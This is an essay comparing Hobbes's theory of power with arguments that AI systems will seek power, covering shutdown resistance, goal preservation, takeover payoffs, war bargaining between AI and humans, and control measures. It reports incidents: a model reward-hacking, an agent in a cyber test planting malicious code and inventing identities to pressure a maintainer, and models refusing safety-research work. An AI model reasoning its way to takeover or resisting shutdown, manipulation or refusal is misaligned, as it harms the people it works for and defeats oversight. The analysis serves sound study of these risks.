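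Increasing one person's power can still reduce another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to increase a user's empowerment in simulated grids that also contained a bystander. The assistant could move boxes out of the user's way, and sometimes into the bystander's. In 27 to 96 per cent of the grids, depending on the conditions, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under a reference assistant. More capable assistants did not always do more harm, so the result gives only limited support to the domination claim.

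Heitzig and Potham try to prevent such losses by combining everyone's power in a way that protects the weakest. They sum 2^(−ξI) over everyone and take minus the logarithm, where a larger ξ means more protection. Suppose four people have one bit each. If ξ is 2, no gain to three of them can make up for the fourth losing her bit, but with a small enough ξ, a large gain could. Choosing ξ is a moral decision that cannot be settled by measuring power.

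In their simple models, a robot with this objective behaves well in most respects. If a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time, for example, the robot asks her to confirm once before it obeys. It usually lets people pause it, but it also usually disables a button that would destroy it, because it could not help anyone afterwards. So even a machine built only to increase people's power would have a reason to keep some power of its own.

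### Can a measure rank every position?

Every measure that refers to goals needs a list of goals and a weight for each. Tarsney assumes almost nothing about what an agent wants. He assumes only that it maximises expected utility, that it is not indifferent between all outcomes, and that nobody knows which outcomes it prefers. He defines an agent's power as the range of lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome.

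Suppose one position offers every lottery that another does, and more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the position with the larger range. The agent may be indifferent, because the extra lotteries may be no use to it, but it never has a reason to choose the smaller range. If the larger range extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent can always shift a little more probability to an outcome it likes better, so it is almost certain to choose the larger. In this sense, power is a convergent goal, one that agents with very different ends have reason to pursue.

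But few real choices are like this, because gaining some options usually means giving up others. Tarsney extends his results to some of these cases by comparing ranges after swapping the names of the outcomes. He then proves that no ranking of all possible positions can match what agents are likely to choose whatever their goals are.

His proof uses two kinds of power that are hard to compare. To see how it works, suppose a company will send Nadia to one of four towns, chosen at random. She can have either the right to veto one town, which leaves a 1/3 chance of each of the others, or the right to nominate one, which raises its chance to 1/2 and leaves a 1/6 chance of each of the others.

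If she dislikes only one town, the veto guarantees her a town she likes, while nominating a town she likes still leaves a 1/6 chance of the one she dislikes. If she likes only one town, the veto gives her a 1/3 chance of getting it and the nomination gives her a 1/2 chance. Someone who knows nothing about her tastes therefore cannot say which right gives her more power, in any sense of power that would predict which right she would choose.

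Averaging over goals only seems to avoid the problem, because it compares the two rights for an imaginary average employee. If the value of each town is an independent random number between 0 and 1, as in the earlier POWER examples, both rights are worth exactly 0.6 on average. But if most employees are hard to please, most of them will choose to nominate.

Turner and colleagues give a similar warning about POWER. In one of their examples, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the alternative leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first action is best for only a third of the randomly drawn goals. POWER is an average over goals, so it can be high because a few goals benefit a great deal.

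Tarsney's results are more useful for predicting the behaviour of an agent that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. If Nadia could choose her town outright, she would do at least as well as with a veto or a nomination, whatever her tastes. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, so most agents would want it unless they already expected to do very well or had to risk a great deal to get it. Tarsney thinks the argument may predict little about agents with many rivals of similar strength, since none of them can hope for so much power.

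A person can have absolute power in this sense without being able to overcome opposition. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but who are so meek that they would accept any other topping one of them suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one friend could be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others could not stop her.

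## How close is the AI power-seeking argument to Hobbes's?

Hobbes's argument and the best-known argument that AI systems will seek power over people both start from the usefulness claim, but they get from there to conflict in different ways. In Hobbes's state of nature, nobody can be sure of getting what she wants, because even the weakest person might stop her. The AI argument is about an agent that may be too strong for anyone to stop.

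### From a chess robot to six premises

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the AI argument in a 2008 talk and published the transcript the next year. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagined a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot has a reason to stop anyone from turning it off, because it could then play no more chess. It also has a reason to copy itself onto other machines and to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal. Its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts, and Omohundro said it would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

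In a later post, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) wrote that his nine-year-old nephew easily followed this logic, while some adults in his audiences stood up red in the face to object. The logic is simple, but it shows only that the chess-playing robot has a reason to stay on, not that this reason outweighs all others. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", but they are unlike Nietzsche's will to power, since the robot would stop seeking energy and matter if they no longer helped it play chess.

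The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general claim in 2012, and it became known as the instrumental convergence thesis. In the passage that Turner and colleagues quote, he says that certain instrumental values would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. His list of these values includes survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Critics such as Thorstad dispute the inference that many agents are likely to pursue these values because they would be useful.

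Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the thesis part of a longer argument. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out six premises about what will happen by 2070. In shortened form, they are:

1. People will be able to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what they could gain from power over humans.
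2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
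6. This will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true. He put the chance that all six were true at about 5 per cent, and a year later raised it to more than 10 per cent.

The usefulness claim supports the third and fourth premises. Carlsmith says that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition", which is also true of power as Hobbes defined it. He adds that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading name than "power-seeking". But the fourth premise requires a threat to people, and a system could seek options without posing one, for example by reading more books. Carlsmith therefore has to add that some of the most useful options involve things people also want, such as money, computers and control over their own affairs.

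One of his examples is an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams still learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. This is a good small example of acquiring resources to serve another goal, but it also involves rivals, since the seekers could use a ramp that the hiders left out.

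### A theorem without a rival

Turner and colleagues proved a version of the claim for the idealised agents covered by their measure, POWER. Their proof concerns which action would be best for the largest number of possible goals.

Suppose an AI system can either let someone shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then settle permanently into any of three others. If the values of the four outcomes are drawn independently from the same probability distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is best in three cases out of four.

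The argument works even if the values aren't drawn at random. Any four different values, such as 9, 6, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Six of these give the 9 to shutdown, and the other 18 give it to one of the outcomes the system can reach by staying on. Turner and colleagues use symmetries of this kind to prove that, in many environments where an agent can be destroyed or shut down, keeping options open is best for most goals.

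The result depends on shutdown closing off the other outcomes. If the system were shut down overnight for maintenance and could still choose any of the three outcomes afterwards, it would have no reason of this kind to resist.

The theorem involves no rival. The calculation would be the same for a machine alone on a planet, provided it had an off switch it could press by accident. The example can include a person guarding the switch, but only as an obstacle. Suppose the four values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and getting past the guard reduces the value of staying on by 0.2. Staying on is then best for 55 per cent of goals. If the reduction is 0.5, staying on is best for only 27 per cent. But unlike Hobbes's householder, this guard never becomes frightened, calls for help or strikes first, so the example leaves out the cause of Hobbes's war, which begins because each side is making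 the same calculation about the other.

### The premises side by side

| | Hobbes | The AI argument |
|---|---|---|
| Ends | Whatever people desire, now or later | Almost any goal, which the agent tries to keep |
| Reason to seek more power | Rivals may take what one has | More options and resources help with the goal |
| Glory | Some people enjoy conquest | Absent |
| Strength | Rough equality | The agent may be far stronger than people |
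| Vulnerability | Even the weakest can kill the strongest | Perhaps nobody can destroy the agent |
| Remedy | A common sovereign | No sovereign could bind a much stronger agent |

The two arguments are most alike in that the conclusion that an agent will want power doesn't depend on its final goals. Hobbes denied that there is any greatest good that everyone pursues. Bostrom similarly holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, a claim that Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) discuss in *Artificial Intelligence* as the orthogonality thesis.

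But Hobbes's people expect to want new things, like the king who takes up music once his throne is safe. Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to resist such a change, because it would play less chess if it also wanted to make music. Omohundro gives the example of a book-loving system that an arsonist persuades to burn books. This would be a disaster by the system's present standards, so it should protect its goals as carefully as its hardware.

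Hobbes can explain why people never have enough power by saying that each desire they satisfy is followed by another. An agent with one fixed goal would keep needing more power only if that goal were unlimited, such as playing as many games of chess as possible. A robot that wanted to win one tournament would soon have nearly all the power it could use, though a little more might still make victory slightly more certain. An agent also needs enough time to gain power. In a later essay, Carlsmith points out that a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into extra computers, however useful they would be.

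Rivals also play different roles in the two arguments. For Hobbes, a modest person cannot stop at modest power because of rivals, whereas Omohundro's robot would want more energy and matter even without them. In Omohundro's talk, rivals make agents more rational. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can waste all her money travelling in circles, and others can profit by selling her the tickets, so she has a reason to make her preferences consistent.

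The AI argument also does not depend on glory, which makes it simpler than Hobbes's. The robot takes no pleasure in its own superiority and will not start a fight over an insult. But an AI system could want power for its own sake. Bales and colleagues mention that people might deliberately give AI systems the goal of seeking power, in which case we would not need instrumental convergence to explain why the systems sought it.

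### What equality does for Hobbes

The equality that makes Hobbes's people dangerous to each other also gives them a reason to make peace, because none of them can expect to win for long.

Hobbes knew that his case for an agreement depended on no person having irresistible power. In chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, he bases God's right to rule on such power rather than on having created people. He adds that if any man had possessed it, there would have been no reason why he should not rule everyone as he saw fit. On this reasoning, a vastly superior agent could rule by right of its power, without a social contract.

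Bales and colleagues describe three ways in which AI systems might become very powerful. They might be much more capable than people at useful tasks such as developing weapons or making money. They might be extremely numerous, since software is easy to copy. Or people might hand power to them, for example by letting them control military drones. Hobbes would have recognised the second and third. In his state of nature, the weak can overcome the strong by combining, though in this case the AI systems might be the ones that combine. People who hand their power to an agent they expect to protect them are doing something close to setting up a sovereign.

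A machine might also be harder to destroy than the people Hobbes describes, who each have only one body. Omohundro's robot could leave copies of itself on computers in ten countries, so destroying one copy would do little to stop it. Hobbes counted the fear of death among the passions that incline people to peace. For an agent that expected its copies to survive, this reason to compromise might be much weaker. But it would still depend on electricity and hardware, and people could threaten every copy at once as long as they controlled these.

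The remedy fails for a related reason. A sovereign can make Anne and Ben disarm because he can use the combined strength of their neighbours. If an AI system were stronger than all those neighbours together, they could not create a sovereign able to punish it. They could only submit to the AI system, which would make it the sovereign.

Hobbes thought that submitting to a conqueror could be a reasonable bargain, in which the conquered obey and the conqueror lets them live. The conqueror has a reason to accept because he needs people to farm, build and fight for him. A machine that could do all this better with other machines would have less use for human subjects, so it would need some other reason to spare them, such as caring about them.

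Hobbes's theory implies that shutting down an AI system would be a problem even if the machine were weaker. He held that a promise not to defend oneself against death is void, since nobody can be expected to keep it. A subject may therefore resist the executioner, and the sovereign deals with this by sending enough guards. If an AI system's goal gives it as strong a reason to avoid shutdown as people have to avoid death, its promise to accept shutdown would be no more reliable. But its makers, unlike Hobbes's sovereign, may be able to build a system that lacks this reason.

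### How much depends on an easy victory

In the same later essay, Carlsmith writes that people often leave instrumental convergence too vague, and that he did so himself. Besides showing that an AI system has some reason to seek power, one has to compare its best plan for seizing power with its best alternative. The comparison depends on how much the system values success, how likely success is, how bad failure would be, and how much the system dislikes what it would have to do along the way.

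His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting about $10 million, but even if she succeeds, she will have to lie, steal and live abroad under another name. The money would be useful for almost anything she wants, but she may still prefer her job.

Suppose an AI system values its ordinary work at 90, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. If success is certain, it should take over, although it gains only 10. If its chance of success is below 90 per cent, it should stay at work. If its dislike of deceiving and harming people lowers the value of success by 20, to 80, it should stay at work even when success is certain.

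Carlsmith argues that the classic version of the AI argument makes this comparison look easy because that version is about a system with a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. If such a system can take over very easily and in a great many ways, it faces little risk of failure and can look for a way that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. A slight preference for more power is then enough for it to choose to take over.

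The classic AI system attacks because it can win easily. Hobbes could not assume an easy victory, since his people are nearly equal. His moderates attack because peace is worth so little to them. Suppose a householder also values success at 100 and failure at 0, but values peace at only 20 because her neighbours may attack at any time. She should fight if her chance of winning is better than one in five.

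This difference affects what might prevent a conflict. Reassuring the householder that nobody will attack her could raise the value of peace from 20 to 90. Reassuring an AI system that already values its ordinary work at 90 would do much less, because it was never afraid of being attacked. It would be better to make takeover harder, or to make the system care more about the people it would harm.

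Carlsmith calls these two approaches option control and motivation control, and notes that societies use both against crime, by making it difficult and teaching children that it is wrong. Hobbes's sovereign also uses both, by punishing offenders and deciding which doctrines people may teach. But Hobbes had to work with people who already had human passions. AI developers have more influence over their systems' motivations, though they may not be able to use it reliably.

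Carlsmith finds it worryingly plausible that a superintelligent system could gain a decisive advantage, especially if AI improves quickly, but he thinks people may well be able to prevent this. He is less hopeful about avoiding a broader condition in which humans stay in control only because AI systems choose not to seize power or because efforts to restrict them keep succeeding.

### Bargaining with a growing power

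In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers what happens when victory is not easy. He assumes AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can anticipate what others will do, and have roughly human-level power. He excludes much stronger systems, comparing them to humans who step on anthills.

He uses a model of war developed by political scientists. Suppose AI systems and people disagree over how to divide resources worth 100, and war would destroy 20 of that value. If each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, each can expect 40 from fighting. Any division that gives both sides more than 40 is better for both than war.

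Unequal power does not immediately remove this reason to make a deal. If the AI systems have a 95 per cent chance of winning, they can expect 76 from fighting and people can expect 4, so both sides would still gain from a division of 85 and 15. But people would have to accept very poor terms, and if the AI systems could win without destroying much, they would have no reason to offer even 15.

War can still happen between near equals if they disagree about who would win. Suppose there is 100 to divide, and the winner of a war would get 80. If the AI systems think they have a 70 per cent chance of winning, they expect 56 from fighting. If people think their own chance is 60 per cent, they expect 48. No peaceful division can give both sides what they expect from war, because the total is 104. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common. Test scores are a poor guide to how an AI system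 would do in a war, nobody has fought an AI system before, and both sides may bluff. Many people may also assume that AI systems will always be docile.

A deal between people and AI systems can fail even when both sides agree on the odds of winning a war. Suppose they will divide 100 this year and another 100 next year, and that a war in either year would settle all remaining divisions but destroy a fifth of what is left to divide. People have a 90 per cent chance of winning this year but only a 10 per cent chance next year. Fighting now is worth 144 to them (90 per cent of 160). If they wait, the AI systems could expect 72 from fighting next year (90 per cent of 80), so people would get at most 28 in a deal that year. Even if people receive all 100 this year, their total is at most 128, so they do better to attack now.

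Both sides would be better off with a peace that gave people 150 over the two years and the AI systems 50, since the AI systems can expect only 16 from an immediate war. But next year the AI systems would have no reason to keep their promise. If people's chance of winning were going to fall only to 60 per cent, a later war would be worth 32 to the AI systems. They could then leave people up to 68 next year, which is enough to make peace possible. Whether peace is possible therefore depends on how far and how suddenly the balance changes, not just on whether one side is growing.

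Goldstein connects this with Thucydides's remark about the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. In his model, people may be in Sparta's position and attack while they still can. The AI systems can foresee this, which gives them a reason to attack first. This is Hobbes's diffidence again, and neither side has to enjoy conquest to have a reason to attack. But Hobbes's people remain roughly equal, so peace doesn't become steadily harder to keep as they wait.

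Some compromises would change the balance of power between people and AI systems. AI systems would become weaker if they accepted an off switch, and stronger if people allowed them to improve themselves. Whichever side gave way would be less able to enforce the rest of the agreement. Hobbes saw the same difficulty in asking one of two enemies to disarm first.

Goldstein also thinks a war between people and AI would be hard to limit. In his example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Anne and Ben face much the same choice. Human armies can often expect restraint from each other at obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians, but AI systems may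 have no civilians or cities of their own to protect in return.

Unlike Hobbes, he does not propose an absolute ruler. He suggests measuring AI capabilities better, limiting their growth, encouraging trade by giving AI systems property rights, and perhaps letting them take part in democratic institutions. These proposals fit his model well, since they make the odds in a conflict clearer or peace more valuable. But someone has to enforce a limit on growth, and human governments can do that only while they are strong enough. Hobbes's question about who has the power to enforce the rules therefore has to be answered before the balance of power changes.

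### What the AI writers cite

The similarities do not show that the AI argument came from Hobbes. Turner and colleagues take their definition of power, the ability to achieve a range of goals, from a 2019 work by the philosopher Faridun Sattarov. They compare their results with economic theories about the best paths of accumulation and with the independent evolution of flight in different animals. Omohundro's talk draws on the economic theory of rational choice. Goldstein places his analysis in the realist tradition and cites Thucydides and the strategist Thomas Schelling, but not Hobbes.

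Hobbes's influence is clear in one case, a Harvard undergraduate thesis. *Escaping the State of Nature* (Long 2019) argues that Hobbes's account of human nature applies strikingly well to artificial agents. It is about cooperation among many AI systems, such as self-driving cars that are each trying to reach their destination quickly, rather than an AI takeover.

Long built a simulated "Civilization Game", in which agents learn by trial and error and can do better by cooperating, but each has an incentive to look after itself. He then let the agents take account of how their opponents were learning, vote by majority, and use the vote to establish a sovereign that altered their rewards. With these three changes, they learned to cooperate. This is some evidence that Hobbes's remedy can work for machines, at least in a simple game. But the game gave the sovereign the power to change every agent's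 rewards. A majority of real agents could do that to a dissenter only if the dissenter was too weak to refuse.

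## Do the objections to Hobbes also count against the AI argument?

Rousseau complained that Hobbes had mistaken the passions of people in society for human nature. Some critics of the AI argument similarly complain that people who expect machines to seek power have mistaken a human passion for a feature of intelligence.

### The machine as a human portrait

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), argues that this fear confuses intelligence with motivation. Natural selection, a competitive process, gave humans both intelligence and a wish to dominate, but engineers could build an intelligent machine without that wish. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made much the same argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019).

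This would be a good objection to an argument based on glory, but Omohundro's chess robot resists being turned off only so that it can keep playing chess. Carlsmith, who lists Pinker, Zador and LeCun among the critics he wanted to answer, also relies on the usefulness of power, not a love of it. The objection does show that a machine needs some goal before power can be useful to it, and intelligence alone may not supply one.

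In a 2017 essay, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang suggested that the machine people fear is modelled on a company. He discussed an imaginary AI system that is told to pick strawberries and destroys civilisation to grow more of them. Chiang thought technology companies already behave this way when they pursue growth at any cost, and that their executives were imagining capitalism without restraints. Macpherson had said something similar about Hobbes. But executives who got the idea from their own companies could still be right about machines. Companies even provide some evidence for the usefulness claim, since a company may try to crush its competitors for profit even though hardly any of its employees enjoy crushing people.

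A machine could also acquire the human wish to dominate through its training. Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of human writing, then train it to behave as they want. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that a model could pick up a power-hungry personality from this writing, much as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything the mastermind is trying to achieve. Such a model would resemble Hobbes's lovers of glory, even though machines did not get the wish to dominate from evolution, as people did. But human writing is also full of pity, fairness and respect for the law, so a model could pick up scruples in the same way.

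Training for profit could produce similar behaviour without any copying. If a company rewards an AI agent for winning market share, training will strengthen whatever behaviour wins it, which may include driving out competitors, even if nobody at the company wants a competitive agent.

### From some power to all power

An AI system could find power useful and still want only a little of it. Thorstad distinguishes three claims and argues that the case for catastrophe depends on the strongest, which is that many kinds of agent would pursue power far enough to disempower everyone else. He thinks neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish this claim.

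The informal argument starts from misalignment, meaning that a system's goals differ from what people want. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely, but points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care about something else so much that it outweighed every other concern.

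Thorstad discusses several small failures. In one, researchers rewarded an agent for seeing fewer dry tomato plants, and it put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. He thinks such mistakes become less likely as systems learn from more varied experience. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and aimed only to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

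This shows that the model can recognise a monstrous plan, but not how it would act if it were working alone on a hard task. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, also complains that many arguments assume AI systems will be wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to understand why they shouldn't. The chess robot example avoids this problem, because the robot could understand the reasons and not care about them. Thorstad's answer is that somebody has to argue that advanced systems will not care, instead of assuming it. That seems fair, but it is equally fair to ask for an argument that they will care.

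Thorstad's objections to the theorem by Turner and colleagues concern how it counts possible goals. When a system had to choose between shutdown and three other outcomes, staying on was best three times out of four. Suppose the designers replace shutdown with what Thorstad calls Dreamland, a set of harmless states, such as counting sheep or counting goats, that the system can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and the three other outcomes remain, the best outcome is in Dreamland three times out of four, so by the same reasoning most systems should go there.

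If this is right, designers have an easy way to make AI systems safe. If it is wrong, this is probably because a sensible system would treat counting sheep and counting goats as nearly the same outcome. But then the number of outcomes is a poor guide to what a system will choose, and the argument that shutdown is unattractive relied on that number. A defender could reply that outcomes in the outside world differ from each other more than those in Dreamland do. This is plausible, but it is a claim about what AI systems will care about, and the theorem was supposed not to need such claims.

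Thorstad also doubts that rearranging an agent's values reveals much about how it will behave. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If he could also blackmail or murder her, three of his four options would be crimes, and most ways of rearranging his values would put a crime first. But the extra options don't make him more likely to commit a crime, because he didn't get his values at random. He got them through his upbringing and his ability to learn. AI developers don't choose a system's values at random either, though they may teach values less effectively than his upbringing did.

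Carlsmith's point about easy victories is the best reply to Thorstad. Moderate scruples are enough to keep someone from robbing a bank, because robbery is risky and the money would buy only a limited amount. A system that was certain to win could gain far more, so it would need stronger scruples to hold back. Thorstad says most people find the prospect of world domination unappealing anyway. That is probably true, but we don't know whether training will make it true of machines.

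### Desires chosen at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the general claim by asking what we should expect a perfectly rational agent, which he calls Sia, to do if we knew nothing about its desires. He assumes that no possible future is more likely than another to suit Sia, and that learning how much it likes one future reveals nothing about how much it likes the others. He proves that, for any two acts in a one-off choice, such as acquiring a factory and dancing the Macarena, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second.

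With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to come out best. Gallow finds that Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. He measures this with the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities:

‖P‖ = √(p₁² + p₂² + …)

An act with one certain result scores 1, and an act with ten equally likely results scores about 0.32. Sia may have a strong preference for or against the certain result, but its preferences about the ten results will partly cancel out, so it is less likely to prefer the second act. This does not obviously make Sia more likely to seek power. Making itself more intelligent, for instance, might leave more to chance, because Sia cannot predict what it would do afterwards.

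Sia also leans towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose five prizes appear on successive days, and the game ends when Sia takes one. The first prize has a one in five chance of being its favourite, so there is an 80 per cent chance that Sia will wait. But this tendency can also lead Sia to risk its survival. Gallow imagines a version in which Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Other things being equal, Sia is more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices.

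Sia's last bias is towards keeping its present desires. If new desires would make Sia choose prize A, the change makes no difference when it already prefers A, and when it prefers B, the change leaves it with the prize it now likes less. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of things that nearly every agent would pursue. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute even this, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

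Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but is "mostly false". He adds that something can be more likely than an alternative and still be unlikely. For example, someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either.

An earlier draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* gives simpler reasons for doubt. Gallow writes that being a billionaire would help him get what he wants, but he doesn't try to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Likewise, a machine whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible should not stop to acquire resources, since that would delay the milk.

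Gallow's assumption that desires are independent of each other favours his conclusion. A machine that wanted paperclips would probably value a future with 1,001 of them almost exactly as much as one with 1,000, and more than one with ten, so a factory would help it a great deal. The same would be true of a machine that wanted staples or bicycles. Gallow has answered critics by asking which distribution of desires they would use instead. Someone who expects goals like these can propose one but has to defend it with evidence about how AI systems form goals. Tarsney's result that most agents would want absolute power does not need such evidence, but it applies only to agents that have a chance of getting it.

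### The comparison with nation-states

Rory Svarc, who thinks people have a reasonable chance of aligning AI, points out that states often have conflicting goals without destroying one another. A state may want more power and still care a little about the people in other states. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* extends the comparison to animals. It argues that rivals with conflicting goals often reach a non-catastrophic balance, and that there is no reason to expect otherwise between humans and AI.

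Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply to Svarc that states keep the peace partly because each fears the damage the others could do, whereas people may be unable to do much damage to a vastly more powerful AI system. The comparison with animals supports them, since humans have wiped out many species that could not fight back, often without meaning to. An AI system might also avoid the tyrant's problem with his guards by using copies of itself.

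They also argue that peace between states looks less reassuring over thousands of years. If the chance of an extinction-level war were 0.1 per cent a year, it would be about 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years. This is a good reason not to rely on a balance of power forever, but it is as much a reason to worry about states as about AI.

Several AI systems might keep each other in check, even if people could not. Cappelen and colleagues accept that people could survive this way if some of the systems cared about them and bargained on their behalf. Amodei is less hopeful, because AI companies use similar training methods that may all fail together. Suppose five systems each have a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. The chance that all five are dangerous is one in 100,000 if the risks are independent, but one in ten if the systems are copies of the same model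 and share all its faults.

Cappelen and colleagues agree with Svarc that wanting some power does not mean wanting it enough to exterminate people, but argue that AI systems may face harsh conditions, in which people constantly replace them with better models, take the products of their labour and frustrate their goals. A system in this position has less to lose from a fight. This makes the AI argument more like Hobbes's, because the system's own insecurity would give it a reason to seek power.

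They break the danger down into the chance that an AI system seeks power and self-preservation, the chance that people treat it very badly, and the chance that, if both happen, the result is catastrophe. With invented chances of 50, 40 and 20 per cent, the overall risk is 4 per cent, and halving each chance reduces it to 0.5 per cent. The example shows why Thorstad and his opponents may not disagree as much as they seem to. He denies that anyone has shown that most agents would go to such extremes, but his opponents need only a modest chance that some will, and they treat instrumental convergence as one danger among several.

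### What a machine would count as power

Montesquieu thought that the first humans could not have wanted dominion because they lacked the ideas it depends on. *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* (2025), a paper from Lingnan University in Hong Kong, makes a similar objection about machines. Arguments for AI power-seeking usually assume that an advanced system would understand how the world works in roughly the way people do. Without this assumption, it is unclear whether the system would pursue money, weapons, political influence or any other kind of power that people would recognise.

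But the paper also warns that such a system might discover kinds of power that nobody has thought of. Suppose guards watch a bank's vault while a machine takes control of the software that schedules repairs. The guards could easily miss this, because they are looking for what a human robber would want. So if the objection is right, the danger is harder to predict but not clearly smaller.

It also applies better to some machines than to others. A system trained only on simulated physics might have no concept of a bank account. A language model has been trained on many descriptions of money, office and reputation, and a company that wants it to run a business will make sure that it understands them. The more useful a system is in human institutions, the more likely it is to recognise the powers that Hobbes listed.

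### Amodei's narrower argument

Amodei thinks AI could be very dangerous but rejects the claim that it will inevitably seek power. In the argument he criticises, developers train a system on many different tasks, such as writing an app, proving a theorem and designing a drug. Gaining power helps with all of them, so the system learns to seek power in general and then does so outside training, at people's expense. He thinks this argument about incentives is too vague to be treated as proof.

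His main objection is that the argument assumes a system that pursues one narrow goal by whatever means work best. He says Anthropic's researchers have found models to be much more complicated. Models acquire many humanlike motives and personalities from human writing, and later training mostly selects among these. That training can also teach a model how to do a task, so the model does not have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

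One of Anthropic's experiments supports him. Researchers told its model Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, began to treat itself as a "bad person", and became destructive in other ways. The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could because this would help them understand the tasks. Cheating was just as useful as before, so the destructive behaviour stopped because Claude saw itself differently, not because bad behaviour had become less useful.

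Amodei therefore defends a narrower argument. AI systems are hard to control and develop strange behaviour for many reasons, and some of that behaviour will be persistent and destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that humans deserve to die for eating animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it must defeat everyone else. He thinks catastrophe is a real risk, but he doesn't think it is inevitable, or that general arguments show it to be probable. His argument requires only a few dangerous systems, much as Hobbes's required only a few people who enjoy conquest.

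A defender of the general argument can reply that power is useful because of how the world works, whatever a model's personality. If one company trains a system that does not seek power, another may train a more effective system that does, and the first company will have to compete with it, just as Macpherson's contented people have to compete in a market. Amodei's evidence comes from models that are still too weak to take over anything, so it may be a poor guide to later ones.

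A system does not have to act on every good argument for gaining power. A programming assistant might recognise that seizing a data centre would improve its chances of finishing a program, and still just write the program because its training taught it to. People also often choose not to pursue power that would help them reach their goals. Competition would favour the power-seeking system only if it were better at the work customers pay for, and most customers would not want an assistant that seizes data centres. The argument that AI systems will seek power is more convincing for work such as war or finance, where the customer wants to beat a rival.

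### What present systems do

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents had access to the open internet, and some of their safety filters were off. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that one agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to press the maintainer to accept it. Cyber Daily adds that the tasks had no apparent solution because of a mistake by the testers. The testers had also not realised that models trained to behave well would still need instructions not to manipulate people. In October AISI published a study of why the model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attacked the project. The incident is a reason not to rely much on GPT-4o's answers to Thorstad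 about what it would do. More reassuringly, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four earlier models, though two of them often refused to help with it. The agent in the July test seems to have been seizing the means to complete its task, which fits the usefulness claim and requires no wish to dominate anyone. This is not good evidence for the accumulation claim. Better evidence would be an agent that finished its task and then kept its false identities in case they were useful for the next one.
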